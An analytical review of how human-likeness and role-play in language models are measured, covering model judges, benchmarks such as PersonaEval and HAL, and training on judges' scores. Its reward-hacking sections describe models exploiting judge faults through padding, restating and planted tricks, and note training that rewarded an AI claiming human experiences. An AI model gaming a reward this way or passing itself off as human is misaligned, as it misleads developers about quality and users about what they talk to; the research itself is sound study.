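A chatbot that plays a character can break character in ways that an ordinary program can detect. In *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025) had a model play a Russian monk in 1125 and asked it who directed the film *Inception*. GPT-4o named Christopher Nolan. It stayed within its character's knowledge in only 6% of such cases, compared with 60% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For other questions, members of the public chose the character's likely emotion or a yes-or-no decision, and the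 researchers kept only the questions on which enough people agreed. The evaluation avoids judge bias, but it covers only single replies and can't measure a character's style or development.

Most researchers use model judges for those qualities. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge must at least be able to tell which character is speaking. Their test gives the judge a line by a named character, a reply by an unnamed one, and profiles of four or five candidates for the unnamed speaker. The judge divides its confidence among the candidates. Most of the 28,565 items come from English novels, and in those the wrong candidates have profiles similar to the right one's.

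Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the speaker 68.8% of the time, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o. Twenty university students averaged 90.8%, but on a different set of 50 questions that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had got wrong with high confidence.

The paper argues that this choice makes the comparison conservative, because people did well even on items that a strong model found hard. But such items may not be hard for people. In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the other character answers him by name. A newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker because the reply sounded cautious, though the speaker was Ron. The students' results suggest that this weakness isn't an isolated case. But nobody knows how the students would do on the full test or how Gemini would do on their 50 questions, so the 22-point difference doesn't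 measure the gap between them.

The way the researchers selected items also lowered the models' scores. They removed very short replies and every item on which Qwen-max, a strong model, was more than 50% confident in the right character. About 26% of the original 110,000 items remained. If we guess that Gemini would have got 95% of the removed items right, its score on the whole collection would be about 88%. The paper acknowledges that the test is best seen as a set of hard cases for Qwen and similar models.

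Some items are also faulty. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates. In another, the answer key gives the speaker as Tywin Lannister from *A Storm of Swords*, but according to the paper's own explanation, the speaker can only be his son Tyrion.

The claim that a judge needs to be able to identify speakers seems too strong. A researcher usually tells the judge which character it is judging. If the character is Pip, a cheerful robot receptionist, a judge could see that "I was tired yesterday too" doesn't suit a robot, even if it couldn't tell Pip from three other cheerful robots. A judge could also recognise a speaker from a name in the dialogue but be unable to tell whether the character was well written. Identifying speakers matters more in group scenes, where a judge might blame one character for another's words.

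*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) found that models' role-play won more pairwise comparisons when the prompts included the characters' names than when the researchers hid them, probably because the models had memorised something about those characters. PersonaEval keeps the names, so its scores may also partly reflect how well a model has memorised the novels.

### Newer judges of role-play

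The newest models in PersonaEval date from the summer of 2025. Models that reason at length did better than most others, so current models would probably score higher. Newer judges have done well on some other role-play tests. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.88. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the majority of three people on 90% to 100% of comparisons, depending on which quality of a character it judged.

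Some of the comparisons in *EvolvingWorld* were probably easy, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro against the much older GPT-4o. Judges do worse when the differences are subtle. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell which responses fitted a personality profile. On its strictest measure, GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on an easy set and 44.6% on a hard one. Subtle differences may also explain much of PersonaEval's difficulty, since its wrong candidates resemble the right one. These results suggest that current judges can often tell good role-play from bad, but may not reliably rank two good performances.

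### When people play the characters

A judge that compares how well chatbots and people play characters has to be fair to both. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 for this fairness. Models and people played characters with private goals, such as buying an antique chair for $80 from someone who wanted to sell it for $90. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the players on seven qualities, including believability, which meant acting naturally and in character. The raters didn't know which players were models.

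The table shows how closely GPT-4's scores correlated with the human ratings in a sample of 200 conversations. It leaves out secret-keeping, which had no figure for human players.

| Quality | When models played | When people played |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial gain | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship with the other character | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
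| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 matched the human ratings better when judging models than when judging people on four of the six qualities. Reaching the goal was the easiest quality to judge for both, perhaps because it has a clear answer, such as whether a buyer got the chair for $80. On believability, the quality closest to human-likeness, GPT-4 judged models poorly and people even worse.

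This seems to conflict with the finding by Bavaresco and colleagues that judges agreed more with people about human-written text. The difference may come from which models were playing. SOTOPIA included some weak ones, and GPT-4's average believability scores ranged from 6.2 to 9.3 out of 10. Weak models often forgot their character or ignored questions, which is easy to notice. If the people all played believably, their scores would differ much less, and even small errors by the judge would lower the correlation. The lower figure for people therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 was biased against them.

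Even so, GPT-4's believability scores were a poor basis for comparing models with people. On the 20 hardest tasks, it gave its own performances an average of 9.25 and people 9.10 to 9.15. Yet GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and habitually rephrased what the other character had just said before answering, which people usually didn't do.

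## What happens when a judge's score becomes the training goal

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to produce whatever scores well. Wrong scores therefore change the model, in addition to misleading the researcher who reads them, which can also happen in a test.

Training can make a chatbot seem more human quickly and cheaply. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) trained three small open models to sound more human in under four hours each. To create the 10,884 examples, they had Llama 3 405B write questions and Llama 3 70B answer each one twice, once prompted to chat as if with a friend and once prompted to be formal.

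The models learned from these examples through preference training. The developer supplies a question with two answers, marks one as better, and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the version used here, also discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour. After training on enough pairs, the model applies the preference to new questions. Çalık and Akkus always marked the chatty answer as better, so they didn't need a judge.

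People then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's and chose whichever seemed more human-like. In 2,000 votes, they chose the trained Llama 89.6% of the time, the trained Qwen 89.5% and the trained Mistral 79.6%.

These votes show that the training greatly changed people's impression of the models, but not that anyone would mistake the models for people, because the comparison included no human answers. A model could beat its earlier version 90% of the time and still lose every comparison with a human. The voters were also mostly high school students who weren't native English speakers, and the website removed emojis, which the chatty prompt had allowed.

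The votes also don't separate a human tone from claims of human experience. In one training example, the preferred answer recalls advice from "my grandma", while the rejected one truthfully says that a language model has no personal experiences. The original models often made such disclaimers in the vote, so some of the 90% may come from votes that rewarded hiding what the model is. Training also lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Llama and Mistral lost about 9 points and Qwen lost 3.

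### How a model finds a judge's mistakes

Çalık and Akkus fixed their preferences in advance. In reinforcement learning, a judge instead scores the model's own replies while it trains. The model writes several replies to the same message, the judge scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, calculates each reply's push as

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

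If four replies score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, normalizing the scores within the group gives the last reply +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If the judge gave the 1.0 by mistake, training pushes the model strongly towards replies like that one.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting faults in the scoring while the quality it should measure stagnates or falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the score into parts:

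judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the judge's total score through whichever part is easiest to raise. A judge that adds a point to every response does no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. A bias does harm when the model can change its output to gain from it, such as when the judge adds half a point for every extra sentence.

A judge may have many such faults, and a model won't exploit them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model produces a trick by how often the judge falls for it:

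exposure = replies per training step × share of replies with the trick × share of tricks the judge accepts

Suppose a judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the model produces it only once in 10,000 replies. With 256 replies per training step, that trick earns about 0.02 rewards per step. A trick that the judge accepts only 30% of the time but that appears in 5% of replies earns about 3.8. In the 12 main runs where a model learned to cheat, the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, meaning the most expected rewards per step, but it was the trick the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

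These experiments used maths problems and a small model, and the researchers planted the tricks, such as answering with a lone "{", because the model rarely produced them unprompted. The principle probably matters more in conversation, because chatbots already write long, agreeable replies, so a judge that favours such replies will often reward them from the first step of training.

### A rising score and worse replies

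In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next. They used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short everyday conversations written by people. For each prediction, the model wrote 16 candidate replies, and the judge, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B, compared each one with the person's real reply. The judge awarded up to one point for matching the real reply's meaning and up to one for including all its information.

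The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. The paper then measured the log-probability of real human replies, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to each word or piece of a word. This equals the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, and a value closer to zero means the model gave the words of the reply higher probability.

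Two annotators also compared the models' replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and picked the more natural and appropriate reply.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Typical probability per word piece | Wins against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 1 in 35 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 1 in 81 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 1 in 27,000 | 0% |
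| Real replies | −1.72 | 1 in 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 1 in 3.5 | 49.75% |

The third column converts the second, assuming natural logarithms averaged over word pieces.

Training on the judge's score made the model worse than no training at all, while training on the real replies brought it close to 50%, where annotators have no overall preference. The last row also used reinforcement learning, but without a judge. The model wrote some reasoning, z, about the conversation, x, and its reward was the log-probability it then gave to the real reply, y. This works because

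log p(y | x) ≥ average over z of log p(y | x, z)

Raising the right side therefore raises a lower bound on the left side, the quantity the researchers care about. But the gain from reasoning is uncertain because the last two rows differ by only about five of 200 judgments.

The models trained on the judge's score learned to write very long replies, reaffirm what the other speaker had said, ask needless questions and offer several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these tricks with filters and a reward based on length, but others appeared.

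Scoring replies for completeness encourages padding. Suppose someone says they fell asleep on the bus, and a friend's real reply is "did you miss your stop". A candidate reply that asks about the stop, sympathises for a paragraph and asks three more questions still contains everything in the real reply, so even a careful judge could give it full marks for completeness, although no friend would send it.

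### How much the failure proves

The log-probabilities exaggerate the contrast somewhat. They favour models trained to raise them, and a model that has settled on one natural reply will give a low probability to another. Reasoning can make this worse, because the model may have settled on particular words by the end of it. The −10.2 therefore doesn't mean the replies were thousands of times less human.

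The win rates are better evidence. Two annotators are too few to distinguish 47% from 50%, but a drop from 36.5% to zero is hard to attribute to their personal preferences. DailyDialog is a narrow collection of short exchanges, so longer or less tidy conversations might give different results.

The judge was also very weak. The tricks that fooled it worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a better judge helps. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the rubric criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between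 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

But even when the strong judge provided the training score, judges without rubrics preferred the model as it was before training. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so training made the answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. The information score in the DailyDialog experiment has the same fault, and a better judge might not have fixed it.

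The judge in that experiment also didn't score human-likeness. Gandhi and colleagues had considered scoring style and intention, but on 50 examples even Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.35. Scores on the two criteria they kept correlated above 0.5. Those examples came from ordinary conversations, though, and a judge that does well on ordinary replies may do badly on the strange ones that training produces.

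### How HAL turns traits into a score

*HAL* starts from a different question, namely which traits separate people from machines. Its authors, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, built the score in three steps:

1. GPT-5 read 557 pairs of Turing test transcripts, guessed which witness was the person and gave its reasons. It was right 65% of the time.
2. The authors condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 statements, such as "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining."
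3. GPT-5 rated how well each statement fitted each transcript, from 1 to 5. A logistic regression then learned how much weight to give each rating when predicting whether the witness was human.

The regression was right about 77% of the time on transcripts it hadn't trained on, even though it saw one witness at a time. GPT-5 therefore seems to have noticed useful traits without knowing how to weigh them, and the known identities of the witnesses supplied the weights. The authors kept the 16 traits with the largest weights, which cost almost no accuracy. The score is

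human-likeness = Σ AᵢWᵢ + b

where Aᵢ is the rating for trait i, Wᵢ is its weight, and b is −2.662. "Brief and casual" has the largest weight, 1.3736. Raising its rating from 2 to 5 adds 3 × 1.3736 = 4.12. If a conversation starts at −2, the regression gives it a 12% chance of being by a person, and this change raises the chance to 89%.

"Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" has a weight of −0.7266, so raising that rating from 2 to 5 subtracts 2.18 from the score. If both ratings rise, the estimated chance that the conversation is a person's reaches only about 49%. Nine of the 16 weights are negative, although GPT-5 had proposed every trait as a sign of a person. A conversation with a 5 on all 16 would score about −0.5, and the formula would rate it as more likely to be a machine's.

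### Why natural phrasing lowers the score

The traits overlap, and a regression weight shows what a trait adds once the others are known. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest example of how this can mislead. Applied to HAL, it might look like this:

brief and casual = h + c

idiomatic phrasing = c

Suppose one rating equals h + c, where h is a habit that only people have, such as not bothering to explain, and c is a general chattiness that a prompt can also give a machine. A second rating, for idiomatic phrasing, equals c alone. Subtracting the second rating from the first leaves exactly h, so the best formula gives idiomatic phrasing a weight of −1, even though idiomatic phrasing alone is no evidence of who wrote the text. Statisticians call such a trait a suppressor. The sign can even reverse, as Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe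 (2008) explain in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, so a trait that is more common in people could still get a negative weight.

The weights may also be specific to one set of games. If the machine witnesses with a persona overused slang and humour while the human witnesses typed short, flat answers, idiomatic phrasing did indicate a machine in those games, but it might not elsewhere. Comparing the average rating of each trait for people and machines would help to separate these explanations.

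A suppressor does no harm while the formula only classifies text, but it's a risk in training. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that changing a suppressor can change a formula's output without changing the thing it predicts. A model trained on HAL's score could therefore gain points by phrasing things unnaturally, without becoming more human-like.

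The score also distinguished people from a model in another setting. In 146 conversations between doctors and patients, the average score was −1.66 when a person played the patient and −4.68 when GPT-3.5 did. A randomly chosen conversation with a human patient would score higher than one with GPT-3.5 about 91% of the time. GPT-3.5 was already old, so this was probably an easy test.

### What training on HAL's score achieved

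Eight models wrote 12,600 doctor-patient conversations for training, based on invented patients, and GPT-5 rated them on the 16 traits. Seven open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, then trained with DPO on 7,175 pairs with clearly different scores. The scores rose for all seven, with no clear advantage for larger models.

Sixty-nine participants played a doctor and chatted with two models playing the same patient, to test whether people noticed a difference. They chose the model that seemed more human-like, with partial credit when they were unsure.

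| Model | Win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B trained with HAL | 61.8% | 1557 |
| Original Qwen2.5-14B | 53.6% | 1519 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% | 1424 |

The improvement is encouraging but modest. The win rates combine results against both opponents. The counts imply that only 108 of the 326 comparisons were between the trained Qwen and the original, and the difference in Elo ratings corresponds to winning about 55% of those. The 8-point gap in win rates has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so it could be due to chance. As in the votes on Çalık and Akkus's models, no real person was among those being compared.

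Some evidence suggests the effect is real. "Brief and casual" changed most in training, and 22 of the 55 participants who explained their choices mentioned brevity. The strange negative weights may have done little harm because the large positive weight on "brief and casual" dominated.

### What separates the failure from the success

HAL's score came from known differences between people and machines, while the DailyDialog judge rewarded overlapping content. HAL also had a much stronger judge. Its model learned from a fixed set of conversations, so it couldn't test new ways to raise its score, as the DailyDialog model did at every step. Any of these differences could explain the results, and comparing the two studies can't show which one mattered.

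Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, come closer to isolating the judge's question. They trained Qwen3-8B to write as particular people do, using two different rewards from the same starting point. One reward measured similarity to the person's real reply. For the other, a large Qwen3.5 model saw the real reply beside the generated one and rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be the person's, with 7 favouring the generated reply:

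reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

The formula treats any rating above 5 as a 5, because early runs produced replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. Training also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the person's.

Human participants then tried to pick the real reply. In chatbot conversations, they picked the generated one 57% of the time after training on the Turing-style reward, compared with 50% for the similarity reward and 49% before reinforcement learning. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50%, 52% and 41%. A judge's score can therefore work as a training goal when the model can try different replies. Rewarding similar content need not go badly either, at least when the model has first learned from real replies and the judge penalises extra material.

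But asking the judge about human-likeness isn't enough. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a chatbot's user. They combined rewards for staying on task with different rewards for sounding natural. A conversation passed if at least one of three detectors scored it as more likely human than not.

| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed |
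|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% |
| None | 42.0% |
| Model judge's rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Model judge's choice between real and generated | 24.5% |
| Small detector, trained once | 11.3% |
| Small detector, retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Both judge rewards did worse than having no reward for naturalness. The fixed detector did just as badly, which suggests that the problem has more to do with the target being fixed than with anything peculiar to language models. Retraining the detector closed loopholes as the model found them.

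These results come from detectors, though, which can flag text that people would accept as human. Even the best model scored as less human than its starting point on two of the three detectors. It improved only on Pangram, a commercial detector that the researchers hadn't trained themselves.

Developers can update a model judge in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically recalibrating one against human labels so that its preferences don't diverge from people's as the model being trained changes. A cheaper check, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to score the trained model's outputs every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. As with a panel, this check would miss a fault that both judges share.

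Nobody has yet trained a model on HAL's score while letting it experiment. Doing so would show whether the model learns to exploit the negative weights. Running that test on DailyDialog, and having people judge the results against real replies, would also allow a direct comparison of the two methods.

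## Why no measurement framework is widely accepted

A fair comparison between HAL and the DailyDialog experiment would need a measure of human-likeness that both teams accept, and none exists. Results depend heavily on which measure is used. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute Turing tests, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. But *HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models played characters with realistic psychology, and GPT-5 came last, behind a Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters.

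The argument that this disagreement can't easily be fixed has five premises:

1. Researchers measure different qualities under one name.
2. No neutral ground truth exists, because people's guesses, real behaviour and expert labels disagree.
3. The right amount of human-likeness depends on the use, so a higher score isn't always better.
4. The available judges aren't neutral.
5. The standard shifts as models and people's expectations change.

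If the qualities, ground truths and uses all differ, there is no single score for everyone to agree on. Even if there were, biased judges and a shifting standard would make it hard to measure.

### Five rival proposals

*A Computational Framework for Evaluating Human-likeness in LLMs' Open-ended Human Behaviors* (ICML 2026) compares models' behaviour with large collections of human behaviour from the web. HumanLLM checks whether a character acts as psychological research predicts. *HLB* (Humanlikeness Benchmark; Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives people and models the same ten language experiments. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) scores dialogues with formulas inspired by a clinical test of social communication. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) has models guess what a real chatbot user would write next.

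| Proposal | Quality measured | Ground truth | Judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Computational Framework* | Rationality, consistency and diversity of behaviour | Human behaviour collected from the web | Statistics | Comparison with real users |
| HumanLLM, by Wang and colleagues | Fidelity to 244 psychological patterns | Checklists that models drew up from research papers | GPT-5-mini | Three experts on 100 scenarios |
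| HLB, by Duan and colleagues | Patterns of response to language | Answers from 1,905 people | A program that sorts answers | Hand sorting of the human answers (kappa 0.993) |
| Deep Persona, by Dror and colleagues | Repetition, attention to new topics, emotional expression | Two sets of human-written dialogue | Mostly formulas | No independent raters |
| Real or Robotic, by Ivey and colleagues | Similarity to a user's next message | What that user really wrote | 21 automatic text measures | Twelve people did the same task |

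### One name for several qualities

The table doesn't cover the full variety of measures. *Evaluating Text Humanlikeness via Self-Similarity Exponent* (Pershin, 2025) uses "humanlikeness" for a measure from the study of fractals. Human texts scored 0.57 on it, but the score doesn't measure whether a reader would think a person wrote the text.

Psychological tests add many more candidates. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tests, describes twelve designed for people and eight question sets used specifically for models. Six of the twelve measure personality or self-image. One of these sorts people into 16 types, another rates five traits, and a third rates six. The other six tests cover mood, aggression and the ability to work out what someone else believes.

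A model's scores on these tests also depend on how the researcher presents the questions. In one study that the survey covers, changing the order of the answer options or switching between three prompts with the same meaning significantly changed the personality scores of nearly every model. TRAIT, a set of 8,000 questions about concrete situations, was less sensitive to such changes. Google Research's *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* adds that traits a model claims in a questionnaire may not show up in its behaviour.

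Having many measures may be normal. Psychologists have used several personality questionnaires for decades without concluding that personality can't be measured. Several measures of human-likeness would do little harm if they ranked models in roughly the same order, but GPT-5's results suggest that they may not. Its prompts in the Turing test and in HumanLLM were very different, however, so a proper check would require running all five proposals on the same models with comparable prompts.

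### Which people are the ground truth?

People can guess wrong in Turing tests, where interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over real people 73% of the time. People can also disagree with benchmark labels. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony and moral judgement. On average, participants matched the official labels 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

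Real behaviour is hard to use as a standard, though it seems safer than a model's judgement, because one person's behaviour is hard for anyone to predict. Ivey and colleagues took 2,000 conversations between people and a chatbot, and had nine models write the user's second message. The models' messages had little in common with the real ones. When twelve people did the same task, they matched the real users' grammar better than the models did, but not their vocabulary, meaning or style, so a poor match on those three doesn't show that a model is unlike a person.

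The models clearly failed at one task, predicting which conversations the user would end. They continued 87% to 99% of the conversations and did worse than chance, while people did better than chance. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used data from 31,865 online shopping sessions. Prompted models reproduced the shopper's actions 11.86% of the time. It's hard to say how bad that is without knowing how often a second shopper would have done the same thing.

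The choice of people can also reverse a verdict, as Deep Persona shows. Its formulas turn each dialogue into a list of scores, s, and measure how far these are from the human average, μ:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

naturalness = exp(−0.089 d²)

Σ measures how much the scores of human dialogues vary and how they move together, so a gap from the human average counts for less where people differ widely. A naturalness of 1 means the dialogue matches the human average exactly, and a value below 0.5 means it differs significantly from the human dialogues. A small Mistral model's answers to mental-health questions averaged 0.05 when compared with everyday conversation and 0.79 when compared with human counsellors' answers.

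Pooling the two groups makes the problem worse. Sarah, a simulated suicidal teenager for training clinicians, scored 0.56 against everyday conversation, 0.33 against the counsellors and 0.92 against both combined. Her score for emotional expression was 0.49, compared with averages of 0.12 for everyday conversation and 1.43 for the counsellors. She therefore seems to have scored well against the combined group by falling between the two, without closely resembling either. The evidence for Sarah is also thin, since it comes from one conversation in which her developer played the clinician.

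Ying and colleagues address part of this problem well by treating the disagreement itself as the ground truth. If 70% of people find a remark supportive, a model of those people should rate it supportive about 70% of the time. This removes the need for a single right answer. But researchers still have to choose whose judgments to use, which they can only do sensibly if they know what the measurement is for.

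### When a higher score is worse

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues point out in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* that human conversation includes misunderstandings and interruptions. A chatbot for renewing passports shouldn't produce these, but a simulated patient probably should produce some, because a trainee clinician will meet them in real patients.

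Human-like behaviour can also do harm. Cheng and colleagues list deception, overreliance and stereotyping among the possible effects of human-like language. Wang and colleagues trained their own models to write a character's inner thoughts, and warn that this can make a chatbot seem to have real experiences. They are especially concerned about children and people who are lonely or grieving, and recommend that companion chatbots regularly remind users that they aren't human.

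Some of the difference between models and people may be deliberate. The forum post *Should we train LLMs to be human* discusses a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes the model's responses less human-like. The post suggests that this could make models worse at understanding what people want, but that some human habits may be worth removing.

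People who disagree about how human-like a model should be could still use the same human-likeness score, just as people who want different room temperatures can use the same thermometer. This seems to me a sound argument for measurement, but it doesn't justify a leaderboard, which treats the highest score as the best.

### Judges that reward good manners

A model can't reliably measure how human-like behaviour is if it confuses being human-like with being nice. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and three experts rate characters in 100 scenarios. For overall human-likeness, the experts gave an average of 84.6 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini gave 53.8, with a correlation of only 0.43. GPT-5-mini gave 5 out of 100 to one character who defensively blamed another group for a failure, partly because of the character's "lack of empathy". People often blame others, so the behaviour was realistic even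 though it wasn't admirable. Wang and colleagues call this confusion "normative confounding".

When the same judge used a checklist of specific behaviours, such as whether the character attributes failure to external factors, its correlation with the experts rose to 0.90 and its average score was within a point of theirs. Ibrahim and colleagues also found good agreement with narrow questions on AnthroBench. Biased judges are therefore easier to fix than the lack of a shared definition, but researchers don't always use such specific questions. *CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, had GPT-5 rate how human each output seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

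A checklist can introduce its own bias. Agreement on whether a character meets an item doesn't show that real people would behave as the item describes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote HumanLLM's scenarios and the behaviour expected in them, and the two models that scored highest were Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They may be better at role-play, and Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did badly because it took the role-play prompts too literally. But models may also score higher when they or related models wrote the expected behaviour, and using a judge from OpenAI doesn't remove any such advantage.

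### Comparing distributions without a judge

The distribution-based approach uses a fixed program to turn human and model outputs into numbers, then calculates how far apart the two sets are, as Nieth and colleagues do when comparing linguistic features. It doesn't ask a model what seems human. *A Computational Framework* applies this approach to online shopping, open-ended questions and movement around cities, and finds that even the best model is far from real users.

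*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) shows how such a comparison can work. It measures how much of the range of human responses a model reaches, and how often the model's responses fall inside that range. It then compares the model with a second group of people:

relative coverage = model's coverage / second human group's coverage

In the bus example, thirty of a hundred friends asked about the stop. A chatbot that always asks about it stays within the human range every time but covers only 30% of the friends' replies. If a second group of a hundred friends would cover 75%, the chatbot's relative coverage is 30/75, or 40%.

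The second group matters because a raw score can be misleading. HLB compares the human distribution of answers, P, with the model's, Q:

score = 1 − ½ [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)]

M is the average of the distributions P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ p log(p/m) measures how far P is from M. In one experiment, people and models read the ambiguous word "post" after a hint at its job-related meaning. 20% of people gave that meaning, as did 52% of Llama 3.1 70B's responses. Treating these as the two distributions for one item, and using base-2 logarithms, gives a score of 0.92. That looks excellent, even though the model gave the job-related meaning more than twice as often as people did. Scoring one group of people against another would show how good 0.92 is.

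Comparing whole sets of outputs can reveal problems that a judge would miss when scoring outputs one at a time. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 45% of the products that simulated shoppers chose were duplicates, compared with 23% for people, though each purchase could look normal on its own. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of failure in simulated users: doing things that real users rarely do, and never doing things that real users often do. It found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators. Combining simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap.

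Comparing the distributions of chatbot and human behaviour can hide whether each reply suits its conversation. A chatbot could joke and offer condolences in the same proportions as people but do so at the wrong times, such as by joking about a funeral. The comparison also can't detect when a chatbot falsely claims something only a human could have, such as a sister. It reveals little about a single reply and doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the writer was human.

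*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* still relies on a small language model to turn responses into numbers, so its results depend partly on which responses that model encodes as similar. Human data from the web may also include text that people copied from chatbots, which would make models look more human-like than they are.

### A standard that keeps moving

Newer models don't always behave more like people. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* compared 34 models with 106 people on a task of listing words that start with a given letter. No model varied as much as the people did, and newer models and reasoning modes often varied less than older models. A test that worked well for one generation of models may therefore miss the main weakness of the next.

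Models can also learn the tests. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it. Children have to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. Ying and colleagues warn that models have probably seen this test and its answer in their training data, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a child's.

People's expectations change too. Some interrogators took ELIZA's rudeness as a sign of a person, which would have made little sense before people were used to polite chatbots.

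Other fields update their standards as they shift. Publishers of intelligence tests, for example, periodically collect new samples of people and recalculate the average. Researchers could do the same for human-likeness and date every score. The main obstacle is cost. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that collecting detailed human judgements is slow and expensive. Di Maio and colleagues favour continuous testing under realistic conditions, which would at least spread that work over time.

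### Defining the concept first

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should borrow a method from the social sciences, which have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. The method separates the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition for the purpose at hand, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. The definition includes indicators, which are observable signs of the concept, and a rule for combining them.

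Their main example is text that demeans social groups. One indicator might be the number of times a text compares a group to animals. The researchers choose the indicators before deciding whether experts, members of those groups or a classifier should do the counting. This order lets people who know nothing about classifiers challenge the definition. Someone with a disability might point out that the indicators leave out calling disabled people "inspirational".

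Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it. Asking GPT-5 to rate how human an output seems is a clear example, because it leaves the definition of "human" to the judge.

They also argue that checking an instrument against labelled data, as some researchers already do, tests only one narrow kind of validity. They agree that getting the field to adopt the method will take a lot of work. A more serious limitation is that the method doesn't establish which definition is right. Two teams could follow it perfectly and still measure different things, though readers could at least see why their results differed.

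### A worked example: a companion chatbot

Suppose a company wants its companion chatbot to answer everyday messages as a friend would, without pretending to be human. The relevant sense of "human-like", of the five, is matching the human spread. The company could call the chatbot human-like if, for each kind of message, it does the same things in its replies as friends do, in about the same proportions.

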